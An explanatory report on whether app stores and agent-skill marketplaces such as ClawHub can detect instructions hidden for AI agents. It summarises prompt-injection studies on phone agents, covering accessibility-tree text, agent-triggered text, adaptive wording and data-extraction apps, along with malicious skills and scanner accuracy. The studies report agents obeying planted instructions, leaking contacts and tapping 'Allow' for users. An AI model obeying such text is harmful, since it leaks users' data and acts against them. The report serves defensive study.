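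Permissions help less when users voluntarily give an app sensitive data. The fake Meta apps did not need to break into other apps' data, because people logged in to Facebook inside them. Permissions on a customer's phone also do not protect the person whose photo the customer uploads to a deepfake app.

Identity checks had mixed results. The App Store listed MySupport's developer as Mkv Srls, which TechSpot's *Spyware disguised as a network utility app sat on Apple's App Store* (2026) describes as a Sicilian construction firm, since liquidated. Osservatorio Nessuno thinks the firm's likely purpose was to pass Apple's developer verification. It is a little strange for a construction firm to publish a network diagnostic tool, and the app's privacy policy named a different company, apparently a fake one. Either detail might have prompted questions. But the registration also helped outsiders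 connect the app to the surveillance industry, because Mkv shared an address with Makrovision, which develops electronic systems for investigations.

The people behind the fake Meta apps used a different developer account for each one. Heer (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, concludes that the threat of a ban, which Apple restated in October in its rules on hidden features, does little to deter them. Apple's standard developer fee is $99 a year, so 19 accounts would cost less than $2,000. The identities are presumably harder to get than the money. The apps seemed to share a template, so comparing them with each other looks more promising than checking each account separately.

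Removing an app stops new downloads but can come too late for people who already have it. Apple removed MySupport six days after the researchers first made contact, and the fake Meta apps one day after Saleh's article. Both removals were fairly quick, but Saleh's test account lasted only a few hours.

In all three cases, people outside the stores discovered the apps. AppleInsider's *Apple pulls fake Meta Ads Manager apps, but ignores the larger pattern* (2026) emphasizes that Apple didn't find those apps first. Apple and Google may often find such apps themselves, but an app that a store quietly catches doesn't become a news story. These cases also don't show how common disguised apps are, because the people who found them knew where to look. Osservatorio Nessuno followed a trail from phishing sites, and Saleh searched for a brand he already knew fraudsters were imitating.

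Outside research is also slow and sometimes risky. Osservatorio Nessuno spent over six months on its investigation and had to use a jailbroken iPhone, one with Apple's restrictions removed, to extract and read the app's code. The two lead researchers asked reporters to withhold their surnames because they feared retaliation from the Italian authorities.

Secrecy also limits how many victims an attacker can reach. MySupport's operators apparently had to contact each target and persuade them to enter a code, which is practical for surveillance but impractical for mass fraud. The fake Meta apps and the deepfake apps needed customers, so their developers bought advertisements, which made the apps easier for outsiders to find. An attacker who targets AI agents may avoid some of this trade-off. The app could be useful to everybody and popular on its merits, and its victims would be whichever users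 let an agent operate it.

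## Instructions inside phone apps that agents see and users do not

Researchers have built apps containing instructions that agents see and users do not, and tested agents on them. The agents often followed the instructions, though how often depends heavily on the agent, the model and the attacker's effort. These experiments provide much less evidence about app stores, because the researchers did not test whether the apps would pass review.

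### Text that exists only in the accessibility tree

Deivasigamani and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands ran the experiment closest to the question. They wrote an Android app that displayed harmless text and carried an extra instruction in its accessibility tree. The user asked the agent to read and summarise what the app displayed. The hidden instruction was to open the phone's settings, look up the build number and include it in the answer.

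A build number identifies the installed version of the phone's software and isn't very sensitive. The researchers used it as a harmless test of whether an agent had abandoned the user's task. They counted an attack as successful only if the number appeared in the agent's responses or logs.

The hidden text was one of nine channels they tested in 420 trials. They used two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two models that anyone can download, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B. The average success rate across channels ranged from 82.2% for MobileRun with Gemma to 15.0% for Mobile-Use with Qwen. MobileRun's average includes a ninth channel, which Mobile-Use lacks and the table omits.

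| Framework and model | Average success, eight shared channels | Success, text only in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 80% | 95% (19 of 20 trials) |
| MobileRun, Qwen | 49% | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 75% | 80% (4 of 5) |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 15% | 40% (2 of 5) |

In all four pairings, the hidden text did better than the average channel. This may be partly because the agent's task was to read the app's content, which included the instruction.

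An instruction doesn't seem to need hiding to be effective. One in an ordinary grocery list, which anyone could have read, succeeded in 90% of trials on MobileRun with either model. Hiding the text helps an attacker because neither the user nor a reviewer looking at the screen can see it.

Mobile-Use with Qwen looks like the safest pairing, but its 40% slightly understates the risk. The agent took at least one step towards the build number in four of the five trials, and finished in two of them. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for that 40% is also wide, from about 5% to 85%.

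The hidden text succeeded in 16 of 20 trials when the researchers ran MobileRun with screenshots and in 16 of 20 without them. With screenshots, the agent received both the tree and a picture of the screen, so it could have detected that some of the text was missing from the picture, but the models apparently did not use this mismatch.

The exact rates probably won't carry over to other agents, because the researchers used one family of Android phones and no commercial models. They also warn that the phone sometimes kept traces of earlier trials, such as a settings page that was already open, which could have made the next attack easier. Still, these limits are unlikely to explain the basic result, which is that the agent usually acted on text an app had placed where only the agent would find it.

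The ninth channel was a written guide that MobileRun can load for help operating a particular app. When the researchers planted an instruction in the guide, the agent followed it in all 20 trials. Such guides are more like agent skills than like anything on a phone's screen.

### Text that a screenshot captures and people miss

Agents that rely on screenshots have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues tried seven attacks on five open-source frameworks, running each attack 20 times on each framework. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks.

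Only two of the attacks put text where a screenshot captures it but a person would not notice it. Another altered the screenshot before it reached the agent, and others involved a fake login page or eavesdropping on what the agent typed. Several depend on the debugging interface that connects these frameworks to a phone, so they may not work against an assistant built into the phone. Most also need a permission that a store can see in the submission, such as the right to draw over other apps. But an app doesn't need that permission to put hard-to-see text on its own screens.

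These tests show that text users don't notice reaches the model, but not how often the model would then do what it says. For the faint text, the researchers checked whether six models, including the fairly recent Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could read it. Each model did so in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness, but the text was a meaningless sentence with no instruction to obey. For the other kind of unnoticed text, success meant that the agent recognised the command.

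The researchers showed an agent obeying such instructions once. They combined three of the attacks against a framework called AppAgent, and the agent ran a command on the computer that controlled the phone. This is serious because an app with limited permissions was able to affect a machine outside the phone. But the attack relied on a programming mistake in how the framework passes on text, which its developers can fix without solving prompt injection.

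Zhang and colleagues assume that the user has already installed the malicious app. They accept that people who use only carefully vetted stores face less risk. This seems reasonable for apps that ask for revealing permissions, but they did not test it because they never distributed their app.

### Text that appears when an agent takes over

A store could try to find such text by running the app and recording everything it displays. *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents*, from October 2025, describes a way to evade this check. The researchers built three Android apps, for messaging, notes and smart-home control, which displayed an instruction only when the input seemed to come from an agent. In their tests, every automated tap triggered the instruction and no human tap did.

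Like the MySupport spyware, these instructions stay dormant at first, but the victim only has to delegate a task to an agent to activate them, and nobody has to send a code.

The app briefly displays the text on the screen while the agent is working, so a user who watched closely would see it. Calling the text "invisible" is therefore a slight exaggeration.

The researchers ran 40 cases on one agent framework with six models. With GPT-4o, the instruction entered the agent's plan in 82.5% of cases, and the agent carried it out in 75%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 37.5% and 25%. Both models date from 2024, so these results shouldn't be used to judge current agents.

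One pattern in the results that may have aged better is the difference between openly harmful instructions and harmless-looking ones. Judging by the percentages, 24 of the 40 instructions were openly harmful. Claude included only 2 of those in its plan, but it included 13 of the 16 that looked harmless, and the agent completed 9 of them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop the harmless-looking ones, because an action like sending someone a note is ordinary and is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it.

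Some agents were safe only because they were bad at operating phones. With Qwen-VL-Max, the hidden instruction took over the agent's plan in 95% of cases, but the agent completed the instructed action in only 5%. This protection disappears as models get better at using phones.

The study assumes that the attacker spreads the app through unofficial markets or gets people to install it directly, so it was not designed around Google Play. The automated taps came through the debugging interface. It is unclear whether taps from a phone maker's own assistant look the same to an app, which matters because the study recommends that defences take such signals into account.

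### Newer models

Newer models resist old attacks fairly well, though this is only partly reassuring. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 83 attack cases in 12 apps, using simulated Android phones. The injected content was visible on the screen, as text in a message or post or as a fake dialog box. The results therefore show whether newer models obey planted instructions, but not how well such instructions can be hidden.

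The researchers first used fixed wording from earlier benchmarks, including *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), a collection of over 500 scenarios in which third-party content misleads a phone agent. They also had a language model write an instruction for each case in a single attempt. Finally, they used an adaptive system that revised the wording after each failure, with up to 15 live tries per task.

| Agent | Fixed wording | Single attempt by a language model | Adaptive wording |
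|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 8.0% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model to locate buttons | 8.0% | 9.2% | 86.3% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5, a small model that can run on a phone | 34.5% | 15.7% | 85.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about as often as the small model did when the attacker kept trying. It failed about 7% of the time against published attacks, so a developer who tested it only on those might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

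The 85.1% needs careful reading, though. It is closer to the share of tasks for which the researchers could find working text than to the chance that one piece of text works on one user's phone. If the 15 tries were independent and each had the same chance of success $q$, then

$$1-(1-q)^{15} = 0.851$$

gives a $q$ of only about 12%. In reality the tries were not independent, because each revision drew on what had gone wrong before. When the researchers removed the revision step, success fell to 28.5%.

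An attacker can run the same tests in private, on a phone with the agent that the victims use, and submit only the wording that worked. This puts the store at a disadvantage, because attackers can test as often as they like before submitting and the store sees none of the failed attempts.

Jin and colleagues also found a fault in how earlier benchmarks measured safety. When a human expert chose in advance where to put the text, the agents never reached it in 12% to 23% of tasks, depending on the agent. A benchmark would count each of those tasks as a failed attack, although the agent hadn't resisted anything. The small model missed the text most often, so this error would inflate its safety score the most.

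Victims may not notice a successful attack. When Gemini could normally complete the user's task, it still did so in 68.1% of the successful attacks that weren't meant to disrupt the task. Users who get the result they asked for have little reason to complain to the store.

### When the app controls the task

An attacker who writes the whole app can also make private data a condition for finishing the user's task. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this with a test app in *Who Asked for My Data?*. For example, a user wants to know the status of a refund, but the shopping app won't show it until the agent opens the contacts app, reads a phone number and types it into a form.

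The app obtained the data in 94.4% of 14,650 trials with nine agents and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini did best, but the app still obtained the data in 81.8% of its trials. The trials used real phones running Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS, and results were similar on each, so the problem isn't confined to Android.

In some trials the agent copied the data manually, and in others it used the phone's sharing function. In a third group it tapped "Allow" on a permission request, which let the app read the data itself, possibly long after the task ended. This last method worked 94.5% of the time. The permission system functioned as designed, but the agent consented on the user's behalf without the user knowing.

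These agents failed much more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did against fixed wording. The models and tasks differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the app's control over the task probably accounts for some of the gap. Wu and colleagues repeated 391 successful attacks with an app that let the agent continue without supplying the data, and only 52% worked. When they kept the obstacle but removed the instructions for getting past it, fewer than 2% worked. Someone who posts a comment can supply instructions, but only the app's developer can block the task until the agent hands over the data.

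Agents refused, cancelled or denied the request in only 357 trials, or 2.4% of the total. Most of the other failures came from agents that got stuck or ran out of steps.

The instructions in these apps were visible, so a store reviewer who reached the right page might well wonder why a refund check needs a number from the user's contacts. The reviewer would lose that chance if a developer put the same kind of instructions in text that only agents receive.

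### Instructions in ordinary posts

Everything so far assumes a dishonest developer, but in *MIRAGE*, published in May 2026, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only enter text in the app. The researchers took 96 screenshots from ten popular apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. They used an image model to write instructions into the places where reviews, comments and other user content appear, producing 1,111 test images. They gave each image to five models with a harmless goal and recorded the next action each model chose.

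The models chose the attacker's action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. The rate depended mostly on what the attacker wanted the agent to do. The most successful group of attacks, which included attempts to make the agent wait or open a link, had success rates as high as 88%. Attempts to make it go back, press and hold, or type text worked least often.

These figures are less certain than those from the other experiments. *MIRAGE* did not test the same models on clean versions of the screens, so some of the counted successes may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. Each test also used one image and one action, and an agent might have corrected itself at the next step. On the other hand, the researchers did not refine the wording against the agents, so a determined attacker could probably do much better than these figures suggest. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, text in messages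 and posts misled Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10.6% of cases with fixed wording and 81.8% with adaptive wording.

The attacks' average success rate was 43% on Amazon and 20% on TikTok, and it rose with the amount of user content on the screen. This is a problem for app review because the most exposed apps are large, legitimate ones that no store would reject.

The researchers posted nothing in the live apps, so they didn't find out whether the apps' own moderation would have removed such posts. Moderators would not easily catch these attacks by looking for odd-seeming posts, because how realistic a doctored screen looked had essentially no relation to whether the attack worked (a correlation of −0.03). A small model asked to pick out the doctored screens caught 58.7% of them but wrongly flagged 36.5% of the clean ones.

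### Scanners, stores and real cases

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing screening when they ran four public security scanners on the 83 packages they had built. None of the scanners flagged anything, though one couldn't read the Huawei packages. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also report no detections for an app that misdirects an agent's taps by switching screens, without relying on hidden text.

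The likely reason is that the apps contain nothing such scanners recognise as malicious. They have forms, permission requests and sharing buttons, as many legitimate apps do, and the harm comes from what the agent does with them. The result of 0 out of 83 is good evidence that ordinary malware scanning won't help. It is weak evidence about what Apple or Google would do with the same apps, because scanning is only part of app review and outsiders can't test the stores' private tools.

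None of these studies reports submitting an app to Google Play or the App Store. Caution is reasonable, because a malicious app that passes review could reach real users. But the Georgia Tech team ran such a test on Apple in 2013, and an instruction can be practically harmless, as with the Radboud team's build number. One carefully supervised submission to each store would reveal more about app review than several thousand more trials on agents.

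The studies also don't test a phone maker's built-in agent. Some use Gemini models, but they run them inside research frameworks, without whatever protections Google has added to its own assistant. Google's list of approved apps would also keep its assistant out of an unknown developer's new app, but it wouldn't block strangers' posts in an approved app. The 85% and 94% figures therefore aren't failure rates for Gemini on a Pixel phone, though they also give no reason to assume that its rate is close to zero.

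None of these studies documents an attack on a real user through a published app. In the "real-world case studies" by Wu and colleagues, the data came from real apps, such as Alipay and Google Keep, but the malicious app was the researchers' own.

This is not strong evidence that nobody has tried it. The researchers were measuring how agents behave and did not search the stores for planted text. The disguised apps that outsiders have caught left traces such as phishing pages, advertisements and stolen accounts. An instruction in an accessibility tree would leave far fewer traces, and if the app had fetched it from a server, the developer could delete it before anyone looked.

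## What marketplaces for agent skills show about scanning

The phone stores remain untested, but marketplaces for agent skills check text written for agents every day. Their results are the closest evidence of how well such checks work. Most of the research concerns ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. By November ClawHub had over 85,000 skills, according to *Skill-Composer* (2026).

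### How ClawHub came to scan skills

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can run commands, change files and use the internet. According to VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, the core of an OpenClaw skill is a file called SKILL.md, which holds the instructions and some metadata. Scripts and other files are optional. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 20% of 67,453 skills came with other files, and 10% included code. When a skill has no other files, a reviewer has only SKILL.md to read.

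At first, ClawHub did not review skills before publishing them. Snyk (2026) reports that a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, so the 12% rate mostly reflects one attacker.

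In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill. As The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains, the system checks a fingerprint of each package against VirusTotal's records. If there is no match, VirusTotal analyses the package, and a Gemini model summarises what the instructions and scripts do. ClawHub approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw admitted that a carefully written prompt injection would not show up in a database of known threats.

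ClawHub also introduced ClawScan, a language model that looks for risks specific to agents. In June, OpenClaw described a fuller process. Static rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA, now check each new version of a skill before publication. ClawScan uses their findings, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, to classify it as clean, suspicious or malicious. Users can report published skills, and severe findings can put a skill or its publisher on hold, according to ClawHub's *Safety and Operations*.

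### Snyk's two figures for prompt injection

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and published the results on 5 February 2026. It found at least one critical issue in 534 of them, or 13.4%, though a critical issue doesn't necessarily mean that a skill is malicious. The most common critical issue was a suspicious download, which the scanner flagged in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. Snyk's staff confirmed by hand that 76 skills, about 2% of the total, were malicious, and eight of those were still available when Snyk published.

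The headline, however, put prompt injection at 36% of skills. That figure covers the 1,467 skills (36.82%) with a security flaw of any kind, including careless ones such as a password left in the instructions. The headline also called them "malicious payloads", although Snyk had confirmed only 76. The scanner for prompt injection, which looks for hidden or deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose, flagged 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, or roughly 100.

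*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later article by Snyk's researchers (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), repeats the 2.6%. It describes the same February scan, so the two figures don't show that prompt injection became rarer. But it lowers the share of ClawHub's skills with embedded secrets, such as passwords, from the first article's 10.9% to 0.7%. The first article also gave 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so somebody may have copied the wrong number.

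Even the 2.6% figure depends on the scanner's definition of prompt injection. In the data Koc and colleagues collected in May, ClawHub's static rules matched prompt-injection instructions in 433 skills, or 0.6%.

All 76 confirmed malicious skills contained patterns of malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Snyk says the injected text makes the agent more willing to run the code. These skills therefore contained code that a conventional scanner could find. An attack that used only text would be harder to detect. It would also be less likely to appear among the 76, because Snyk's staff looked for malicious skills among those the scanners had already flagged.

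For the same reason, Snyk's claim that its critical-level scanners detect 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills is hard to interpret. The scanners helped choose the skills they were tested on, so they were almost bound to do well. Snyk also reports no critical-level false positives among the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be about 3%, and it could well be higher for less polished skills.

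### Rules, model judges and test runs

Static rules search a skill's files for patterns, such as a command that deletes files or a download from an unknown site. They are fast and produce the same result every time. But they often miss harmful requests written in ordinary language, because the same request can be worded in countless ways.

A scanner can instead give a language model the skill's files and a list of risks, and ask it for a verdict. The model can compare the skill's description with its instructions to the agent. Its verdicts are less predictable than those of fixed rules, though, and it has to read text that the attacker wrote.

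In dynamic analysis, an agent uses the skill in a sandbox. ClawScan does not do this, according to a ClawHub audit page (2026). Koc and colleagues say that none of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes what an agent does with a skill.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports the best independent test of ClawHub's scanners. Two people labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. They decided that 69 skills raised a concern that deserved human review and the other 111 did not.

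| Scanner | Share of concerning skills flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Static rules | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% |

The language model found far more than the others, but it still missed about four in ten and wrongly flagged nearly one in five of the acceptable skills. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the human reviewers would have flagged 24%. A concern could be something like a poorly explained privacy risk, so these skills weren't necessarily malicious. The rates may not hold for ClawHub as a whole, because Xiong and Zhang could choose only from the 276 skills whose files matched an archive from March.

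The scanners also disagree. Koc and colleagues found that all three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawScan ruled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7% of them, even though it flagged nearly half of all skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. This is plausible, since VirusTotal specialises in malware and SkillSpector in risky instructions. But frequent mistakes would also produce disagreement, and the audit by Xiong and Zhang suggests that they are part of the explanation.

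ClawScan flagged 37.8% of the skills as suspicious. One was a remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw contributor. It seemed genuine, but it accepted commands through channels that its description barely mentioned, so a warning seems reasonable. But if more than a third of all skills carry warnings, many users will probably learn to ignore them.

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) built a local copy of ClawHub's review process as it worked before SkillSpector and tested it on 94 skills, each with one deliberately harmful instruction added. The copy flagged all of them but classified only 68% as malicious. On ClawHub, the other 32% would have stayed available with a warning.

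The researchers then disguised the instructions in four ways, and between 36.5% and 100% of the skills were not blocked, depending on the method. Trying to talk the model into a favourable verdict worked least well, barely raising the share from the original 32%. This is mildly encouraging, because one might expect a model that reads the attacker's text to be easy to manipulate. Saha and colleagues recommend that marketplaces review whole files and treat suspicious verdicts more strictly. Production scanners may perform differently, but the experiment also shows that outsiders can build a fairly good copy of ClawHub's review, which an attacker could use to test skills before submitting them.

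### Five skills that stayed available

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. VirusTotal and ClawScan were both in use during that period. OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

Two of the skills were disguised as assistants for financial traders and installed programs that steal data from Macs. They closely resembled the skills from the campaign Koi exposed in February, yet ClawHub's audit passed one and had given no verdict on the other. The third carried malware from an earlier campaign in a form that evaded the scanners. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. Better scanning would have helped with all three, as would acting on findings that researchers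 had already published.

The other two skills are more relevant to agent-only content, because they made money from the agent's own behaviour.

One skill, called money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server. The skill's instructions required the agent to always use the referral links in that list, which contained the publisher's affiliate tracking. Users who asked for advice were therefore shown advertising, and the publisher could change the recommended products at any time without updating the skill.

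The instruction was in plain Chinese in the SKILL.md file, where anyone could read it. Referral links are common and often legitimate, so a scanner can't treat every one as an attack. This skill was abusive because the publisher's commission influenced the advice, and detecting that would require understanding the user's interests. Unit 42 also had reason to be suspicious because the server's domain had appeared in earlier attacks.

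The other skill, letssendit, recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme in which they pooled money in the operator's digital wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to them. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' activity for real demand, and the operator could sell at a profit. Unit 42 calls this fraud but does not say how many agents took part or how much anyone lost.

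Neither scheme needed conventional malware, because the agents followed the instructions in the text. Some people evidently already find it worthwhile to misuse agents this way.

### SkillDetonate: judging a skill by its effects

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dynamic scanner called SkillDetonate. It gives a skill to an agent in a sandbox and ignores the agent's opinion of the skill. When the agent or one of the skill's scripts tries to read a sensitive file, such as one that holds login keys, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker in place of the contents, so the real secret never enters the test.

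SkillDetonate then tracks the marked data. The agent has seen only the marker, so if the marker appears in something the agent writes, that text must draw on the sensitive file. Programs are harder to track because they may compress or encrypt data, so SkillDetonate treats everything a program writes after reading marked data as marked too. If the skill creates new instructions while it runs, SkillDetonate also passes those to the agent so the test covers them.

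It reports a skill as malicious if the skill sends marked data to an outside address not on an approved list, writes outside permitted folders, or downloads, installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious skills from a benchmark, each in one plain and two disguised versions. It detected 96.7% of them. Its false-positive rate was 2%, but that comes from three errors in 150 tests of only 50 different harmless skills, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

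SkillDetonate kept false positives down by tracking where data went. Without that step, its detection rate barely changed, but its false-positive rate rose to 16%. A harmless skill may need to read a login key, and tracking can show whether the skill then sends the key to an unknown party.

Ji and colleagues also tested SkillDetonate on real malicious skills, keeping the 622 out of 703 whose harmful behaviour could run in their sandbox. It detected 87.3% of these, averaged over plain and disguised versions. Counting the 81 excluded skills as missed would lower the rate to about 77%.

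On plain versions alone, the dynamic test wasn't always the best.

| Scanner | Benchmark attacks detected | Real malicious skills detected | False-positive rate | Average time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's static scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| An agent asked whether the skill is malicious | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |

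Cisco's scanner did better on the real skills, probably because many of them used familiar methods. But disguised skills got past most of the static scanners the researchers tested, while SkillDetonate detected at least 83% of malicious skills in every version. It makes sense to use both, with the static scanner catching the easy cases using few resources.

Testing ClawHub's 85,000 skills at 153 seconds each would take one machine about five months, or 100 machines about a day and a half. That looks practical for ClawHub. A 2% false-positive rate, however, would be a much heavier burden for a phone app store.

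Most of the misses on real skills happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, which left nothing to detect. A skill that does no harm in the test may still work on a user's less cautious agent. Ji and colleagues suggest training a test agent that follows every instruction. Other misses involved skills that needed a server or account the sandbox didn't have. A skill may also be designed to detect the sandbox and act harmlessly there, as disguised phone apps do during review.

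SkillDetonate would probably not have flagged money-radar. As Unit 42 describes it, that skill sent no secrets to its publisher and did not need to change protected files. A rule against payments the user hadn't requested might catch letssendit, but it's hard to write a rule that recognises biased financial advice. The benchmark also left out attacks that rely on deceiving people (social engineering). The 97% is therefore good evidence about theft and tampering, but little evidence about an agent that only gives its user bad advice.

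### Descriptions that win the agent's choice

A malicious skill has to be found and chosen before it can do anything. Saha and colleagues used 100 ClawHub skills to test whether small wording changes could make this more likely.

To test whether skills could be made easier to find, researchers added a short piece of text to each SKILL.md file and measured how well the file matched a search. The modified version scored higher than the original in 86% of comparisons. When it competed with 20 leading skills in its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In a more realistic test that also counted downloads, the modified skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases.

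In the selection test, an agent chose between two skills that did exactly the same thing. The only difference was that one skill's description had an extra sentence, such as one that exaggerated its abilities or claimed it was trustworthy. Across four models, the agent chose that skill 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the sentence had no effect. Real agents may choose among many skills that differ in useful ways, so the effect could be smaller in practice.

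A scanner that looks for malicious instructions probably won't flag a flattering skill description, since honest publishers write them too. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out that skill selection affects competition as well as security, because it determines which skills agents use. It also notes that an agent rarely checks why it selected a skill before running it.

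This finding probably applies to phones. Android's AppFunctions system lets an agent choose a function by its written description, so a developer could word the description to attract requests that another app would handle better. Google receives the description with the app, so it could check whether the description matches what the function does.

### What changes in a phone app

ClawHub's scanners had little success finding concerning text with fixed rules. A language model finds more but also raises more false alarms, and a test run can catch what both miss if the agent does something that a rule forbids. Phone app stores should expect the same results, because they don't depend on whether the text is in a skill or an app.

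However, Snyk's and Koi's figures for the share of skills that are malicious (2% and 12%) can't be treated as estimates for app stores such as Google Play. ClawHub began with almost no barriers to publishing, and its skills can use whatever access the agent has. Apple checks developers' identities and reviews every update, and phones restrict what each app can do.

Skills differ from phone apps most in what a reviewer can see. A skill's instructions are usually in the package, whereas a phone app can fetch its text from a server after review. But Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, also relied on outside material that could change their behaviour. One skill, for the website Moltbook, downloaded its instructions again on every run, so the operator could redirect every user's agent without a new review.

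Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. ClawHub could realistically require this of most skills, but a phone app store could not, because a shopping or messaging app is useless without content from a server. Amazon had a similar problem with add-ons for Alexa, its voice assistant. Koc and colleagues cite a study of over 90,000 Alexa add-ons that found weak vetting and changes on developers' servers after approval.

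A phone app store may find instructions to agents easier to judge than a skill marketplace does, if it can obtain the text. Such instructions are normal in a skill, but a notes app has little reason to tell an agent to open another app and copy data from it. Help pages written for people could still cause false alarms.

Outsiders can also check skills far more easily than phone apps. Koi, Snyk and Unit 42 could read the same files that an agent would. Researchers can download many phone apps, but they can't collect everything the apps' servers might send. Apple and Google also keep their scanning tools private, which makes it harder for attackers to test their methods in advance and for anyone else to measure how well the tools work.

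Publishing the text doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it, though. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days, to 65,175 skills in June, and that 78% of those had no stars or comments from users. The public can also lose access. During their study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline, and ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments.

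## Could review be extended to find instructions for agents?

A phone app store's review could compare what a person sees with what the accessibility tree contains, search for text that addresses an agent, let a test agent use the app, and repeat these checks after publication. Researchers have built and measured parts of these checks for documents, web pages and agent skills, but apparently nobody has published a test on an app store's submissions.

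### Comparing the screen with the accessibility tree

This check needs a running app. For each screen, software saves a screenshot and the accessibility tree. It then looks up each node's position and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in that part of the screenshot. It lists the words that are in the tree but not in the screenshot, for a person or another program to judge.

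Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest a comparison like this for phone agents but did not test it. The best evidence comes from work on documents. Murray's *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that looks for hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. It picks out passages that resemble a short list of known injection phrases, then runs OCR on the part of the page where each passage should appear. If the suspicious words are missing from the image, the tool reports them. It doesn't need to know how someone hid the text, which is an advantage because there are many ways to do it.

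Murray ran the tool on all 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all by mistake, for a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. It also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that Murray had confirmed contained one. But Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for typical injection phrases, several of which closely match the tool's own list. The tool might well have missed an instruction in unfamiliar words.

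Similar tools exist for apps. They don't look for instructions to agents, but a store could build on them. *Too Much Accessibility is Harmful!* (Mehralian, Salehnamadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that finds parts of Android apps that a screen reader can reach and other users can't. The tool then operates the app through assistive technology to confirm each finding. *ScreenAudit* (2025) uses a language model to check what a screen reader announces, and the faults it reports include labels that give blind users information sighted users don't get.

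The main failure is text in the screenshot that people don't notice. OCR may still read it, in which case the screenshot matches the tree. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, showed such text to 195 people, and none noticed it unprompted. Of the 186 who viewed a screenshot containing it, 37% still couldn't see it after the researchers told them where to look. Murray's tool blurs faint areas before reading them, so that it doesn't read what a person couldn't, but nobody has shown that this works on phone screens.

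*CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that a detector reading only the text stored in a document can miss an attack in the rendered image, while one relying only on OCR can miss text hidden in the file. A store would need to examine both the stored text and the rendered image.

The comparison also does nothing about instructions in plain view, such as the grocery list in the Radboud experiments.

### Why unseen text is often legitimate

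Finding unseen text is probably easier than deciding which of it matters, because screen-reader labels don't normally appear on screen either. *ScreenAudit*, for example, recommended the label "Add new location" for an "add" icon that had no proper label. If a developer took this advice, a check that simply compared an app's text with what is visible on screen would flag the new label.

Mismatches in the other direction are common too. *Towards Automated Accessibility Report Generation for Mobile Apps* (2023) cites an earlier study in which 59% of app screens had at least one visible element with no match in the app's structured description, and 94% of apps had at least one such screen. A store that flagged every mismatch would therefore flag nearly every app.

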